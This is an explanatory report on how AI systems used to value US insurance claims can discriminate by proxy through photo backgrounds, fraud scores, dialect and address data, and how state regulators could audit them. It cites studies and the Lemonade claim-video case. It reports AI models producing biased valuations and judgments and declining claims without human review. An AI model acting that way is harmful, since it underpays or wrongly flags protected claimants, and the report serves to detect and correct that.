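# Proxy discrimination in AI insurance claims valuation and how regulators can audit it

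## How AI values insurance claims, and what proxy discrimination means

Claims valuation is the process of deciding how much an insurer owes on a claim. It includes steps that affect the amount, such as fraud screening and repair estimates. Many US insurers now use AI for some of these steps. The software takes in photographs, call recordings, written descriptions, addresses and claims histories, and returns scores, routing decisions and dollar amounts.

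Some of that material also contains information about who the claimant is. Race, sex and disability are protected traits, which means the law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly based on them. Even if nobody enters a protected trait, a system can pay people less because of it by using a proxy, which is a variable or image feature that predicts the trait and can stand in for it. Detecting this is mainly the job of the states, which regulate most American insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC writes model rules that are binding only in states that adopt them.

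### From first report to payment

In one ordinary claim, a car rear-ends a driver waiting at a light. She uploads photos of the crushed bumper through her insurer's app, and the next morning her neck hurts. In another, hail breaks the shingles on a man's roof, rain stains his bedroom ceiling, and he phones his insurer. Insurers arrange the steps of valuing a claim differently, and some run several at once.

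Triage is usually the first step. The software uses the report of the claim (typed text or a call transcript), the policy record and the address to route the claim to quick payment, a desk adjuster or an inspector's visit. A claims manager or the assigned adjuster can change the route. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023), a memorandum by Vermont's insurance commissioner, reports that 44 of the 194 home insurers in a ten-state survey used AI for triage. Home insurers' claims models most often used the home's loss history, roof data from outside firms, and geocodes (map coordinates for an address).

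Around the same time, a second model scores the claim for fraud. It uses the details of the loss, past claims and sometimes links between people to produce a number or a flag. A flagged claim goes to investigators, who can clear it. A low score can help the claimant. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) notes that insurers also use AI to pick out low-risk claims for fast handling. Twenty-four home insurers told regulators that they used social network data in fraud detection. Hardly any home insurers gave customers more information about their data than the law requires, so the man with the damaged roof could wait weeks without learning that a score had delayed his claim.

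The software next estimates the loss from photos. For a car, it uses the driver's pictures and the vehicle identification number to produce a list of damaged parts, whether to repair or replace each one, the labour hours and a total. For a house, it uses pictures of the roof and ceiling to estimate the damaged area and the price of the work. An appraiser on the insurer's staff can change any line of the estimate, and a body shop that finds more damage behind the bumper can ask for more money. The pictures also contain contextual cues, which are details of the claimant's appearance or surroundings that have no bearing on the loss, such as a driveway, a sofa or a hand in the corner of the frame. Outside vendors build most of the tools that estimate losses from images, according to Gaffney, while insurers tend to build their own triage models.

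A badly damaged car may not be worth repairing. Suppose the owner's car was worth $9,000 before the crash, in a state that treats a car as a total loss once repairs reach 75% of its value, or $6,750. If the repair estimate from photos is $6,500, the car goes to the body shop. If it is $6,900, the car is a total loss, and a different tool estimates its market value by comparing its model, mileage, options and condition with those of similar cars for sale nearby. The insurer pays that value minus the deductible, the part of the loss that the policyholder bears. An adjuster can correct the inputs, and the owner can dispute the value with listings she finds herself.

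A similar step applies to the house, because many policies pay only the depreciated value of an old roof, at least at first. If a new roof costs $14,000 and lasts 20 years, a 10-year-old roof has lost half its value, and after a $1,000 deductible the insurer owes $6,000. If the software estimates that the same roof is 12 years old, the payment drops to $4,600. An in-person inspection or a dated receipt from the roofer can correct that estimate.

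A neck injury is hard to price because no invoice exists for pain. Injury software produces a settlement range based on what similar claims have settled for, using the diagnosis and treatment codes in the medical records, the length of treatment and the place where a lawsuit would go to trial. The adjuster negotiates within that range, or outside it with a supervisor's approval.

To make an offer, the insurer combines these figures and applies the policy's limits. The software may calculate the amount itself, subject to the adjuster's approval. Gaffney also mentions models that estimate the probability of litigation. An insurer that used this probability to set offers would pay less for the same damage to people unlikely to hire a lawyer.

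The usefulness of the adjuster's review depends on what the software shows her. In a draft of its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questionnaires for examiners, NAIC (2026) distinguishes three levels. Under automation no human intervenes, under augmentation the system suggests an answer to the person who decides, and under support it supplies information without suggesting an answer. More than 60% of the home insurers' triage models augmented human decisions, while more than 60% of their models for estimating losses from images only supported them. The second figure may be too high, because an adjuster with forty open files who sees "$6,500" on her screen has been given an answer, even if the insurer classifies the model as support. The classification matters because the draft treats only models that automate or augment a decision as having direct consumer impact.

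Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the NAIC's working group in August 2026 that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He said that where the output matters, the review has to be meaningful, because a reviewer who lacks the information, time or authority to reject a result will tend to accept it. He added that agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were still mostly in early pilots.

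Either claimant can dispute the payment by sending a competing estimate, asking for a second inspection, complaining to the state insurance department or suing. Many policies also have an appraisal clause, under which each side hires an appraiser and an umpire settles any remaining differences. AI plays a smaller part in disputes. Some home insurers reported using language software to gauge the intensity of complaints, but staff still decide how to reply. Correcting the data behind a valuation can be harder than disputing the payment. Many home insurers skipped the survey's question about corrections, and of those that answered, slightly under half let customers challenge or correct claims data beyond what federal credit-reporting law requires.

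### How many insurers use AI in claims

The most detailed public counts come from surveys that NAIC member states ran among auto insurers in 2021 and home insurers in 2023.

| | Auto (2021) | Home (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers answering | 193 | 194 |
| Using, planning or exploring AI in any operation | 169 (88%) | 136 (70%) |
| Using, planning or exploring AI in claims | 155 (80%) | 117 (60%) |
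| Using, planning or exploring AI in fraud detection | 112 (58%) | 107 (55%) |
| Using AI to estimate losses from images | 55 | 36 |
| Using AI to determine settlement amounts | 50 | 2 |

The percentages in Cole and colleagues' table include both companies that run a model and companies that are only thinking about one. Gaffney gives a lower figure, 54%, for home insurers that reported using AI in claims. Regulators also surveyed only larger companies, and in the home survey they counted only "more advanced" models. That excluded generalized linear models, a statistical technique insurers have long used, so an insurer could use one to score claims and still report no AI.

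The last row bears most directly on payouts, but its auto figure is five years old. The NAIC's newest survey, from 2025, covers health insurers, 54% of which were using, planning or exploring AI in deciding claims. Reports from 2026 differ on AI use across the industry. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites a finding by the rating agency Moody's that two-thirds of insurers and brokers have AI in production across core operations. Three months earlier, *Most P&C insurers remain stuck in the AI pilot stage* (Rodriguez, 2026) covered research by the consultancy Capgemini into property and casualty insurers, which write home and auto cover. Moody's also counted brokers, which may explain part of the difference. Neither report is about claims alone, so an examiner still has to ask each company what AI it uses.

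### What counts as discrimination

Insurers discriminate, in the neutral sense of telling cases apart, whenever they charge a new driver more than an experienced one. Legal terms identify the kinds of discrimination that may be wrong, but people in the industry use these terms inconsistently. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, explains what different people mean by them.

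Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of a protected trait. An insurer that told its adjusters to offer Black claimants less would be doing this. So would one that told them to offer less in postal codes it had chosen for their racial make-up.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the harm. Courts test for it in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the practice causes the harm. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the same interest without the harm. Whether disparate impact applies to insurance is disputed. Minutes of a March 2021 committee meeting of the National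 Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2021) record the view that disparate impact "has always been legal within the insurance industry", but also a call for more discussion of cases where the evidence of unfairness is overwhelming. Chibanda, writing a year later, knew of no successful disparate impact suit against an insurer.

In insurance law, unfair discrimination means treating like cases differently without a justification the law accepts. The exact test varies by statute. Under the NAIC's model rating law, prices are unfairly discriminatory if the differences between them "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Chibanda gives the example of an insurer that charges owners of red cars more when the data show no extra risk. This is unfair discrimination even if red cars are equally common in every racial group. A rating plan can also charge a minority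 group more on average, because the group's drivers are younger, without being unfairly discriminatory.

Proxy discrimination is a contested term. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define it narrowly as a facially neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link to that group. They imagine a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are strongly linked to some cancers. Membership is useful to the model because it suggests a family history of cancer, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if most of the people paying more are Black.

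A statistical check separates the two cases. Membership stops predicting claims once the model includes applicants' genetic risk, but it predicts claims as well as before if the model includes race instead. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a simpler example from lending. A change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts each explain half the variation in loan defaults, but neither explains any of it once marital status is added to the model.

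In practice, a variable is rarely a pure proxy. The Federal Trade Commission ran this kind of check on credit-based insurance scores in 2007. Controlling for race, ethnicity and income reduced the scores' effect on predicted risk but did not remove it, so the scores acted only partly as a proxy. The check is also hard to run because insurers generally do not record race.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that when the law bars an AI from using a predictive trait, proxy discrimination is close to inevitable, because the model is built to find whatever correlates with its target. If obvious proxies such as postal code are removed, the model relies on less obvious ones. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for legislators, Prince (2020) gives the example of shopping at a men's clothing store, which could predict auto claims because it correlates with gender.

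The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, uses the term more broadly. It at first equated proxy discrimination with disparate impact and later defined it as "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes" for protected classes. Under the later definition, any unjustified gap between groups counts, whatever causes it. The main trade association for home and auto insurers instead requires intent, as NCOIL did in its 2021 draft. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators debate need for proxy discrimination protections in insurance*, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asks why regulators need the term if the question is whether disparate impact is a problem.

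One answer is that an examiner who finds a gap knows something may be wrong, but she needs to identify a proxy to know where to look. The most useful definition of proxy discrimination for auditing claims is therefore worse treatment of a protected group through a proxy, whether or not anyone intended it. Requiring intent would excuse nearly every machine-learning system, since a company can use one without anyone there knowing which features most affect its valuations.

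### Why a claim differs from a price

Insurers base premiums on predicted losses, so within the limits of each state's law they may charge a customer according to what similar customers tend to cost. A claim is for a loss that has already occurred, so the policy and the damage determine the amount, and the cost of other people's losses is irrelevant.

A model can easily mix the cost of a claimant's own damage with what other people have been paid. Suppose the software estimates $1,400 of damage from a photograph. Because photographs can mislead, the builder blends that estimate with the average past payment in the claimant's postal code, weighting them 80% and 20%. If the average is $900, the final estimate is 0.8 × 1,400 + 0.2 × 900 = $1,300. If the average is $1,900, it is $1,500. Over thousands of claims, the blend may well match past payments better than the photograph alone, so a system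 trained only to reduce error may learn something similar without anyone designing it to. Actuaries openly blend individual and group experience when they set prices, which is good practice, but in claims valuation the same method can give two drivers with identical bumper damage estimates that differ by $200.

The example also shows how Prince and Schwarcz's mechanism works in claims, with one difference. They have in mind traits that truly predict the outcome. Race does not predict the cost of a bumper, but if adjusters once paid less for the same damage in Black neighbourhoods, it does predict past payments. A model trained on those payments predicts them better by finding proxies for race, and the more closely it matches them, the more closely it repeats the underpayment.

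Insurers can fairly object that an address sometimes belongs in an estimate because labour costs vary between towns. But the right input is the local labour rate, which an examiner can check against repair shops' invoices. Insurers can also point out that every estimate is a prediction, since nobody knows what lies behind a bumper until a mechanic takes it off. That uncertainty ends when the mechanic looks, and the insurer can then pay the difference. Injury claims fit the argument less well, because a settlement range for pain is a forecast of what a jury or a negotiation would produce, and no later invoice corrects it.

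Fraud screening is the hard case because it really is a prediction. The insurer owes nothing on an invented loss, but it cannot investigate every claim and must choose which to investigate before it knows which are fraudulent. A fraud score does not lower the amount owed on an honest claim, but it brings delay and demands for documents, and some people will accept a smaller offer to be done with them. Black homeowners suing State Farm allege harm of this kind. According to Cole and colleagues, the homeowners say the company's algorithmic tools produced racial disparities in how it processed claims, and they compare their experience with that of a white neighbour who had similar roof damage.

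The data behind such scores can be misleading even when the scores are calculated correctly. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 claims, 2% of them false. Investigators check a random 10% of claims in the first neighbourhood and 5% in the second, and catch every false claim they check. They find 20 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. The insurer's records now show twice as much fraud in the first neighbourhood, and a model trained on those records will lead the insurer to send more investigators there.

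If fraud rates did differ between groups, though, an insurer could correctly say that its score was accurate. Prince and Schwarcz reply that accuracy does not justify using a feature that works only by tracking a protected trait, because laws against rational discrimination exist to prevent worse outcomes for protected groups. Whether or not the rates differ, the insurer has better evidence to use, such as a photograph that predates the hailstorm or an invoice from a body shop that does not exist. This evidence predicts fraud just as well after an analyst controls for race.

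## How a photograph or video can reveal who the claimant is

A claimant's photos nearly always show more than the damage. If a driver photographs her crushed bumper where she parks, the pictures may also show part of her street, her neighbour's porch and her own hand holding back the loose plastic. An adjuster at the scene would notice the same things and could decide to ignore them. Whether these details affect a software valuation depends on how the software's builders trained it, and they may not know whether the details have an effect.

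### From pixels to a dollar amount

The software shrinks each photo to a fixed size and divides it into small squares. In a vision transformer, a common type of image model, each square becomes a list of numbers, and the model repeatedly updates every list using the lists for the other squares. This helps it distinguish a dent from the shadow of a tree, but the squares showing the street can also change the numbers for the squares showing the bumper.

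The model uses these numbers to label the pixels that show damage and the car part they belong to. A further step estimates how bad the damage is, and rules or another model convert that estimate into a list of repairs and labour hours. The insurer then prices the work and applies the policy's terms. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes the same division of labour for storm damage.

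A small change in the model's assessment can change the payment a lot because repair decisions have thresholds. Suppose repairing a bumper costs $400, replacing it costs $900, and the software recommends replacement when the model gives at least a 50% probability that the bumper is beyond repair. If the model outputs 52% with a garage behind the car and 47% with a row of parked cars behind it, the estimate is $500 lower with the parked cars.

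The system's design determines how much of a photo's background reaches the model. Some systems find the damaged panel and crop the photo to it, which leaves little of the street except reflections in the paint. Others pass the whole photo to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in text. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on labelled photos of car damage. The resulting model classified damage about as well as conventional image models. One reason for trying GPT-4o was that conventional models struggle to account for lighting and weather. A model that can use the sky to interpret a scratch can also use background details that hint at who the claimant is, such as the driveway.

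*Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) combines the two designs. A specialised model marks the damaged pixels, and a vision-language model then uses the marked area as a guide to write the assessment. When the researchers removed the marks, the text became less specific and contained more ungrounded claims.

Some details in the frame are contextual cues in one claim and evidence in another:

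| In the frame | What it can suggest about the claimant | When it bears on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Driveway, garage or street | Income, kind of neighbourhood | Seldom for a collision; a garage may explain why hail missed a car |
| Furniture, flooring, objects on a wall | Income, age, religion | When the claim covers those items |
| Neighbouring houses | Income and racial make-up of the area | When their roofs show that the storm hit the street |
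| Hand, face or mobility aid | Skin tone, sex, age, disability | Almost never, apart from checking identity |
| Wear on the car or roof | Income | Often, because it affects depreciation and the age of the damage |

Wear is the hardest to classify, because it predicts the owner's income and also affects what the insurer owes. Comparing photos from before and after a storm can separate old deterioration from new damage, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out. Without an earlier photo, the software has to estimate the damage's age from its surroundings. If a bedroom ceiling already needed painting, the software can mistake a week-old stain for old damage.

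### What a cue can change

A cue can affect a claimant in three ways, and an examiner needs a different measurement for each. Suppose several drivers have identical dents that each cost $1,000 to fix.

Lower accuracy means estimates vary more in some settings. For $1,000 of damage, photos taken in a dim car park might produce figures from $700 to $1,300 that still average $1,000, so the insurer overpays some of these drivers and underpays others. A systematically lower estimate reduces the average. If every photo taken on a run-down street produces a figure close to $880, the insurer consistently underpays drivers there by about $120. A claim with a higher fraud score can still be estimated at $1,000 but spend six weeks with an investigator.

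Lower accuracy can also lower an estimate when most of the errors are missed damage. For a car with five dents at $200 each, software that finds 90% of dents in sharp photos and 75% in blurry ones would produce average estimates of $900 and $750. If the blurry photos come from older phones, the owners of those phones would lose $150 on average, even though the software infers nothing about them.

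No public experiment appears to have measured these effects in a working claims system. The experiments below tested image models on other tasks, so applying their results to claims is an inference. The only case from an insurer is Lemonade's, and the evidence for it is mostly the company's own statements.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. Suppose an insurer trains a model on 500 photos of badly damaged cars and 500 of lightly damaged ones. Most of the badly damaged cars were towed, so 450 of their photos show a tow yard and 50 show the owner's home. For the lightly damaged cars, 450 photos show the owner's home and 50 show a yard. A model that looked only for the yard's chain-link fence would be right on 900 of the 1,000 photos. But it would classify all 50 badly damaged cars photographed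 at home as lightly damaged, and its overall accuracy of 90% would not reveal that error.

The best test of this on property damage uses satellite images. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined nine models that grade the damage to each building by comparing images from before and after a disaster. Since a disaster usually damages whole streets, a model can score well by grading the street instead of each building. The researchers picked out the buildings whose condition differed from their neighbours', which were only 3.6% of the 53,850 in the test set. When a damaged building stood among mostly intact ones, the models detected the damage between 50% and 68% of the time, while their accuracy on buildings that matched their surroundings was about 95%.

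A lone damaged building might simply be harder to recognise, so the researchers also ran a controlled version. They cut out 500 damaged buildings, each with a thin rim of ground, and pasted them into vacant lots among intact buildings without changing a pixel of the building itself. They did the reverse with 500 intact buildings. The results cover seven of the models and leave out floods:

| What the researchers did | How often the models reported damage |
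|---|---|
| Moved a damaged building among intact ones | 11–23% |
| Moved an intact building among badly damaged ones | 73–87% |
| Removed the building and left the damaged surroundings | 56–89% |

The last row is the most striking because the models graded the damage to buildings that were no longer there. Two of the nine models take the building's outline as an input, but they did only slightly better than the rest on buildings that differed from their neighbours. An insurer's assurance that its software locates the damage before grading it is therefore weak evidence that the background has no effect.

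The first row shows the error that would cost a claimant money. It resembles the case of a homeowner whose roof failed in a storm that left the rest of the street undamaged, and insurers can use this kind of imagery to decide which properties to inspect and to make early estimates. However, Guo and colleagues varied the damage to neighboring properties, not the wealth of the street. Damage next door is a very good predictor of damage, so a model is likely to learn to use it. The look of a poor street is probably a weaker predictor, and its effect on an estimate could be much smaller.

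A model is also sometimes right to use a house's surroundings. The grading scale behind these images counts water around a house as damage, so a model that grades flood damage by the surroundings is following the definition. Similarly, hail on the roof next door is legitimate evidence that hail fell.

When the researchers trained a model on only the building and a four-pixel rim around it, moving the building hardly affected the results. The model still reported damage in 90–91% of the relocated damaged buildings and in only 4–5% of the relocated intact ones. But cropping lowered the overall score from 0.785 to 0.744, so an insurer that crops its photos may lose some accuracy on ordinary claims.

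Background also misleads general-purpose models on much simpler tasks. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked such models to count things in altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as the stripes on a logo with an extra one added. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The models had apparently used the scene to identify the subject, then given its usual number. A repair model could similarly recognise a kind of street and estimate the damage that usually goes with it. Nobody seems to have published a test that changes the setting behind a damaged car and records the estimate.

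### Thin coverage of poorer homes and older cars

Even after cropping, the model that received only the building missed 38–46% of the destroyed buildings that stood among intact ones, six to seven times its miss rate where the destruction was widespread. Guo and colleagues say this is because the training data held few isolated cases, and a single collapsed house may look different from one in a field of debris. Removing contextual cues does not help a claimant whose kind of damage is rare in the training data.

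Claims data probably underrepresent older cars and poorer homes. Many owners of old cars drop collision cover because the car is worth little, so an insurer collects fewer photos of old cars with crash damage, and a disproportionate share of those come from third parties hit by its customers. Tenants in run-down flats are less likely than homeowners to have insurance at all. A model trained on these photos therefore learns from more examples of recent bumpers and smooth plaster than of rust and old panelling.

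An average can hide large errors on a small group of claims. Suppose a vendor tests its software on 10,000 photos, of which 9,500 show newer cars and 500 show cars more than fifteen years old. If the estimates are off by 8% on the newer cars and by 20% on the older ones, the vendor can truthfully advertise an overall error of 8.6%. Overall scores hid a similar weakness in the satellite models. The model with the highest overall score of the nine had won an international competition, but it came fifth on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

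The first direct evidence on income came from object recognition. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested commercial image-recognition services on photos of household items from homes around the world and found that they did worse on items from low-income homes. Those services are long out of date, and the income range was far wider than any within one American state. A newer study, *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), found that vision-language models also favour wealthier places when asked to work out where a photo was taken. Models may therefore recognise the surroundings of a claimant in a poor area less reliably, but they may also have less to infer from as a result.

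Training methods matter as well as the number of photos. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* reports that its model lost all ability to locate tiny areas of car damage when trained with focal loss, a standard technique for rare categories. An objective that trains the model to separate damage from background worked better. A vendor can therefore follow normal practice and still produce a model that fails on small or unusual damage.

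### What general models infer about people

General vision-language models are more likely than a model built only to find dents to have an internal measure of income or ethnicity, because they learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures of everything. According to *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), earlier experiments showed that such models can infer demographics, location, socioeconomic status and lifestyle from innocuous images. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a test in which models profile a person from a set of photos, an approach that improved the accuracy of their inferences. A roof claim can include a dozen pictures, and a sofa in one and a family portrait in another may reveal more together than separately.

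*CityLens* (2025) tested 17 vision-language models on predicting socioeconomic indicators from street-level and satellite images, and found that they still struggled to make accurate predictions across different places and topics. This is somewhat reassuring for a single claim, but less so for a whole portfolio. A weak guess about income that slightly reduces estimates would be invisible in one file but could still add up to a large sum over 50,000 claims.

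Insurance research has shown that a picture of a house contains information about the person living in it. In *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk of its resident*, Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019) looked up the addresses of 20,000 of an insurer's clients on Street View and recorded features of each house, such as its age, type and condition. Adding those features substantially improved predictions of car accidents over the insurer's own model. The study concerns pricing, not claims, but a house cannot cause its resident's car accidents, so the features must be proxies for something about the resident.

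Two years later, another group of actuarial researchers, in *Rethinking Representations in P&C Actuarial Science with Deep Neural Networks* (2021), used pictures of the insured property but not of customers, because of the potential for discrimination. That precaution excludes faces but not the information Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński had found in pictures of houses. A claim for hail damage comes with the same kind of pictures.

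In *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values* (2026), researchers in Sweden had a general multimodal model rate the heritage value of buildings from street photos. The model tended to give higher scores to buildings where richer people lived. The researchers conclude that the model reproduces a bias, but acknowledge that richer people do tend to live in buildings with heritage value. Without an independent measure of each building's heritage value, nobody can say how much of the gap is error. The same problem would arise with a model that rated roofs lower in poor areas, where more roofs may be in bad condition.

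*Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) rates the condition of American buildings from Street View images, which is closer to an insurer's task. The paper leaves to future work whether brightness, contrast, architectural style or building type biases the ratings, so an insurer that bought such a tool would have to test for those biases itself.

Experiments on people's appearance can be better controlled. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits the face in a real photo to show a person of a different race or gender, and keeps the clothing, room and pose the same. The model then chooses which of two versions of the person looks likelier to have a higher income. Since only the face differs, any consistent preference must come from it.

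*VIGNETTE* (2025) tested GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models and an open model on 100 paired images and found that they chose some identities more often than others. All four rarely chose people labelled Chinese or Russian. Older open models had also seldom chosen people labelled Vietnamese, but the newer commercial models favoured them. The commercial models also differed from one another, so which claimants are at a disadvantage could change when an insurer switches vendors or a vendor updates its model. The figures for any one group are rough because the 100 pairs covered many identities, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models.

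*CSR-Bench* (2026) compares how models handle questions that invite stereotypes, with and without pictures. Every model did poorly on text alone, and most did worse once pictures were added. The score fell by 13.3 for the open model Qwen3VL-8B, by 34.3 for its reasoning version and by 29.0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A few models, such as InternVL3, held steady or improved slightly. *CSR-Bench* attributes the drop to models basing their answers on irrelevant visual details. In the same way, a sofa in a claimant's photograph could affect the valuation of a ceiling repair.

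These tests are very different from calculating a payout. They ask for a judgment about a person, and some force a choice between two people, while a claims prompt asks for damaged parts and labour hours. A model could favour one face when asked about income and still return the same number of hours for both. A stereotype is most likely to matter when the instruction is open-ended, such as a request to summarise the claim and note anything suspicious.

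### Lemonade's claim videos

Lemonade is an American insurer that sells renters, home, car and pet cover through an app. A customer with a claim answers questions from a chatbot named AI Jim and records a video of herself explaining what happened. The claims file then includes her face, voice, accent and living room, even when the claim is for a stolen bicycle.

On May 24, 2021, the company posted a Twitter thread about how it used data to reduce the share of premiums it paid out in claims. It wrote that its AI "carefully analyzes these videos for signs of fraud" and could detect "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers could not. The thread also mentioned 1,600 data points. VICE reported that the company could collect that many from one video of a customer answering 13 questions. *AI Insurance Company Faces Class Action for Use of Biometric Data*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, instead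 describes them as data gathered about each customer and used by a chatbot to quote insurance. If Carlton Fields is right, most of the 1,600 points may have had nothing to do with claims.

Critics took the posts to mean that Lemonade judged honesty from faces. Vanian (2021) reported in *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I* that some compared the idea to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sarcastically thanked the company for a new example of "AI snake oil".

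Lemonade deleted the thread on Wednesday and published an explanation. Lemonade (2021) said "non-verbal cues" was a bad choice of words for the facial recognition it used to flag claims submitted by the same person under different identities. Human investigators then reviewed those claims. The company said that it did not use emotion recognition, that nobody could deduce fraudulent intent from facial features, accents or skin tone, and that it had never let AI reject a claim. It also tweeted that its systems did not evaluate appearance, skin tone or disability, even "by proxy", according to Claims Journal (2021). Neither statement included test results, and a company cannot know that it avoids proxies without testing for them.

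Reporters soon noticed that the company's filing for its 2020 stock market listing had described AI Jim as settling about a third of claims by "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". In *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*, a CNN report published by KTVZ, a spokeswoman said AI Jim is a brand name covering both AI and simple preset rules. The rules could decline a claim if the policy was inactive or the loss was smaller than the deductible.

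The distinction is reasonable, but it protects claimants only if the inputs to the rules do not come from AI. Suppose the deductible is $500 and an image model estimates a claimant's damage at $480 when a mechanic would charge $600. A preset rule would deny the claim, and the company could truthfully say that AI had not denied it. Nothing in the record shows that Lemonade's software worked this way. An examiner who is told that AI never denies claims should ask where each figure used by the rules comes from.

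The explanation also leaves open the possibility of discrimination through fraud screening. Lemonade promised that AI would not reject claims, but a false match would still send an honest claimant to an investigator. The CNN report notes that facial recognition is less accurate for people of colour. Suppose the software compares each new video with 10,000 stored faces and makes one false match per million comparisons for white claimants and five per million for Black claimants. It would then wrongly flag about 1% of honest white claimants and 5% of honest Black claimants. These rates are invented, and Lemonade has published no error rates by race, but the example shows how small error rates add up when the software makes thousands of comparisons for every claim.

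Lemonade's chief financial officer, Tim Bixby, told Claims Journal that the system had caught people filing repeated claims under several names, even in disguise. Using a face this way is legitimate because it helps establish whether the claim is genuine. Bixby added that the system looked for clues in how customers described their losses, including words they did not use.

The lawsuits that followed were about consent. In July 2021, Illinois customers sued Lemonade for collecting their facial geometry (Shaak, *AI-Driven Insurer Lemonade Illegally Captures Ill. Residents' Biometric Data, Class Action Alleges*). In August, Mark Pruden sued in federal court in New York, alleging that Lemonade had broken its own privacy policy and New York law by analysing customers' biometric data without permission. He had filed a claim for a lost piece of jewellery worth $3,500 on about May 25, the day after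 the thread appeared (Adriano, *Lemonade faces class action over alleged mishandling of biometric data*). In February 2022, Lemonade asked the court to dismiss the case, and in May the parties told an Illinois court that they had settled.

Lemonade agreed to pay $4 million and admitted no wrongdoing. Top Class Actions reports that the settlement covered people who submitted claim videos between June 25, 2019, and May 27, 2021, the day after the retraction. Lemonade had stopped collecting biometric data from the videos that month and agreed to delete what it held. Carlton Fields reports that $3 million went to about 5,000 people in Illinois, where the biometric privacy law lets individuals sue, and $1 million to about 110,000 people elsewhere. Divided evenly before fees, that is $600 a person in Illinois and about $9 in the other states.

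No court ruled on whether the software treated any group of claimants worse, because neither suit depended on it. The episode is therefore good evidence of what an insurer collected and how unclearly it described its system, but it doesn't show whether payouts were discriminatory. Lemonade's *Form 10-K* (2023), its annual report to investors for 2022, warned that the company's algorithms "may lead to unintentional bias and discrimination", and still described AI Jim as declining claims without human intervention.

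Lemonade still asks claimants for a video. Its *2025 Form 10-K* reports that it had automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish by the end of 2025, and the filing's description of AI Jim no longer mentions declining claims. An examiner would have to ask which models, if any, now process the videos, and whether investigators can receive the models' output.

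## How wording, voice, address and past payments carry the same information

A claim can reveal who filed it even without photos. Cropping the street out of the pictures of the driver's crushed bumper still leaves the insurer with her written account of the crash, her answers by phone, her address and years of records of what it paid her neighbours.

### Dialect, names and fluency

Insurers can use language models to summarise a claimant's statement, sort claims or draft an offer. A biased summary could reduce a claimant's payment even if it contains no dollar figure. If it describes her as agitated and vague about the time of the crash, an adjuster may offer less without reading her statement.

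In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a sociolinguistics experiment by giving models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asking them to judge the writers. The prompts never mentioned race. In a mock trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% of the time when the defendant used standard American English. When sentencing defendants for murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard American English.

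When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human raters' feedback had improved those direct answers but made no clear difference to the dialect effect. Larger models showed a stronger dialect effect.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts. Rewriting a text in African American English cut the share of "yes" answers by 77 percentage points on whether it sounded professional and by 69 points on whether the writer sounded educated. It raised the share for anger by 15 points. The first two gaps are so large partly because the texts contain many dialect features, and neither question decides a payout. The anger question is closer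 to insurance practice, since some home insurers already use language software to gauge how heated a complaint is.

Ranking claims against one another may increase dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in different dialects, first separately and then together. DeepSeek-V3's rating gaps between dialects grew by about 52% on average when it rated both tweets at once. Retraining a smaller model to score the pairs equally narrowed some gaps and widened others.

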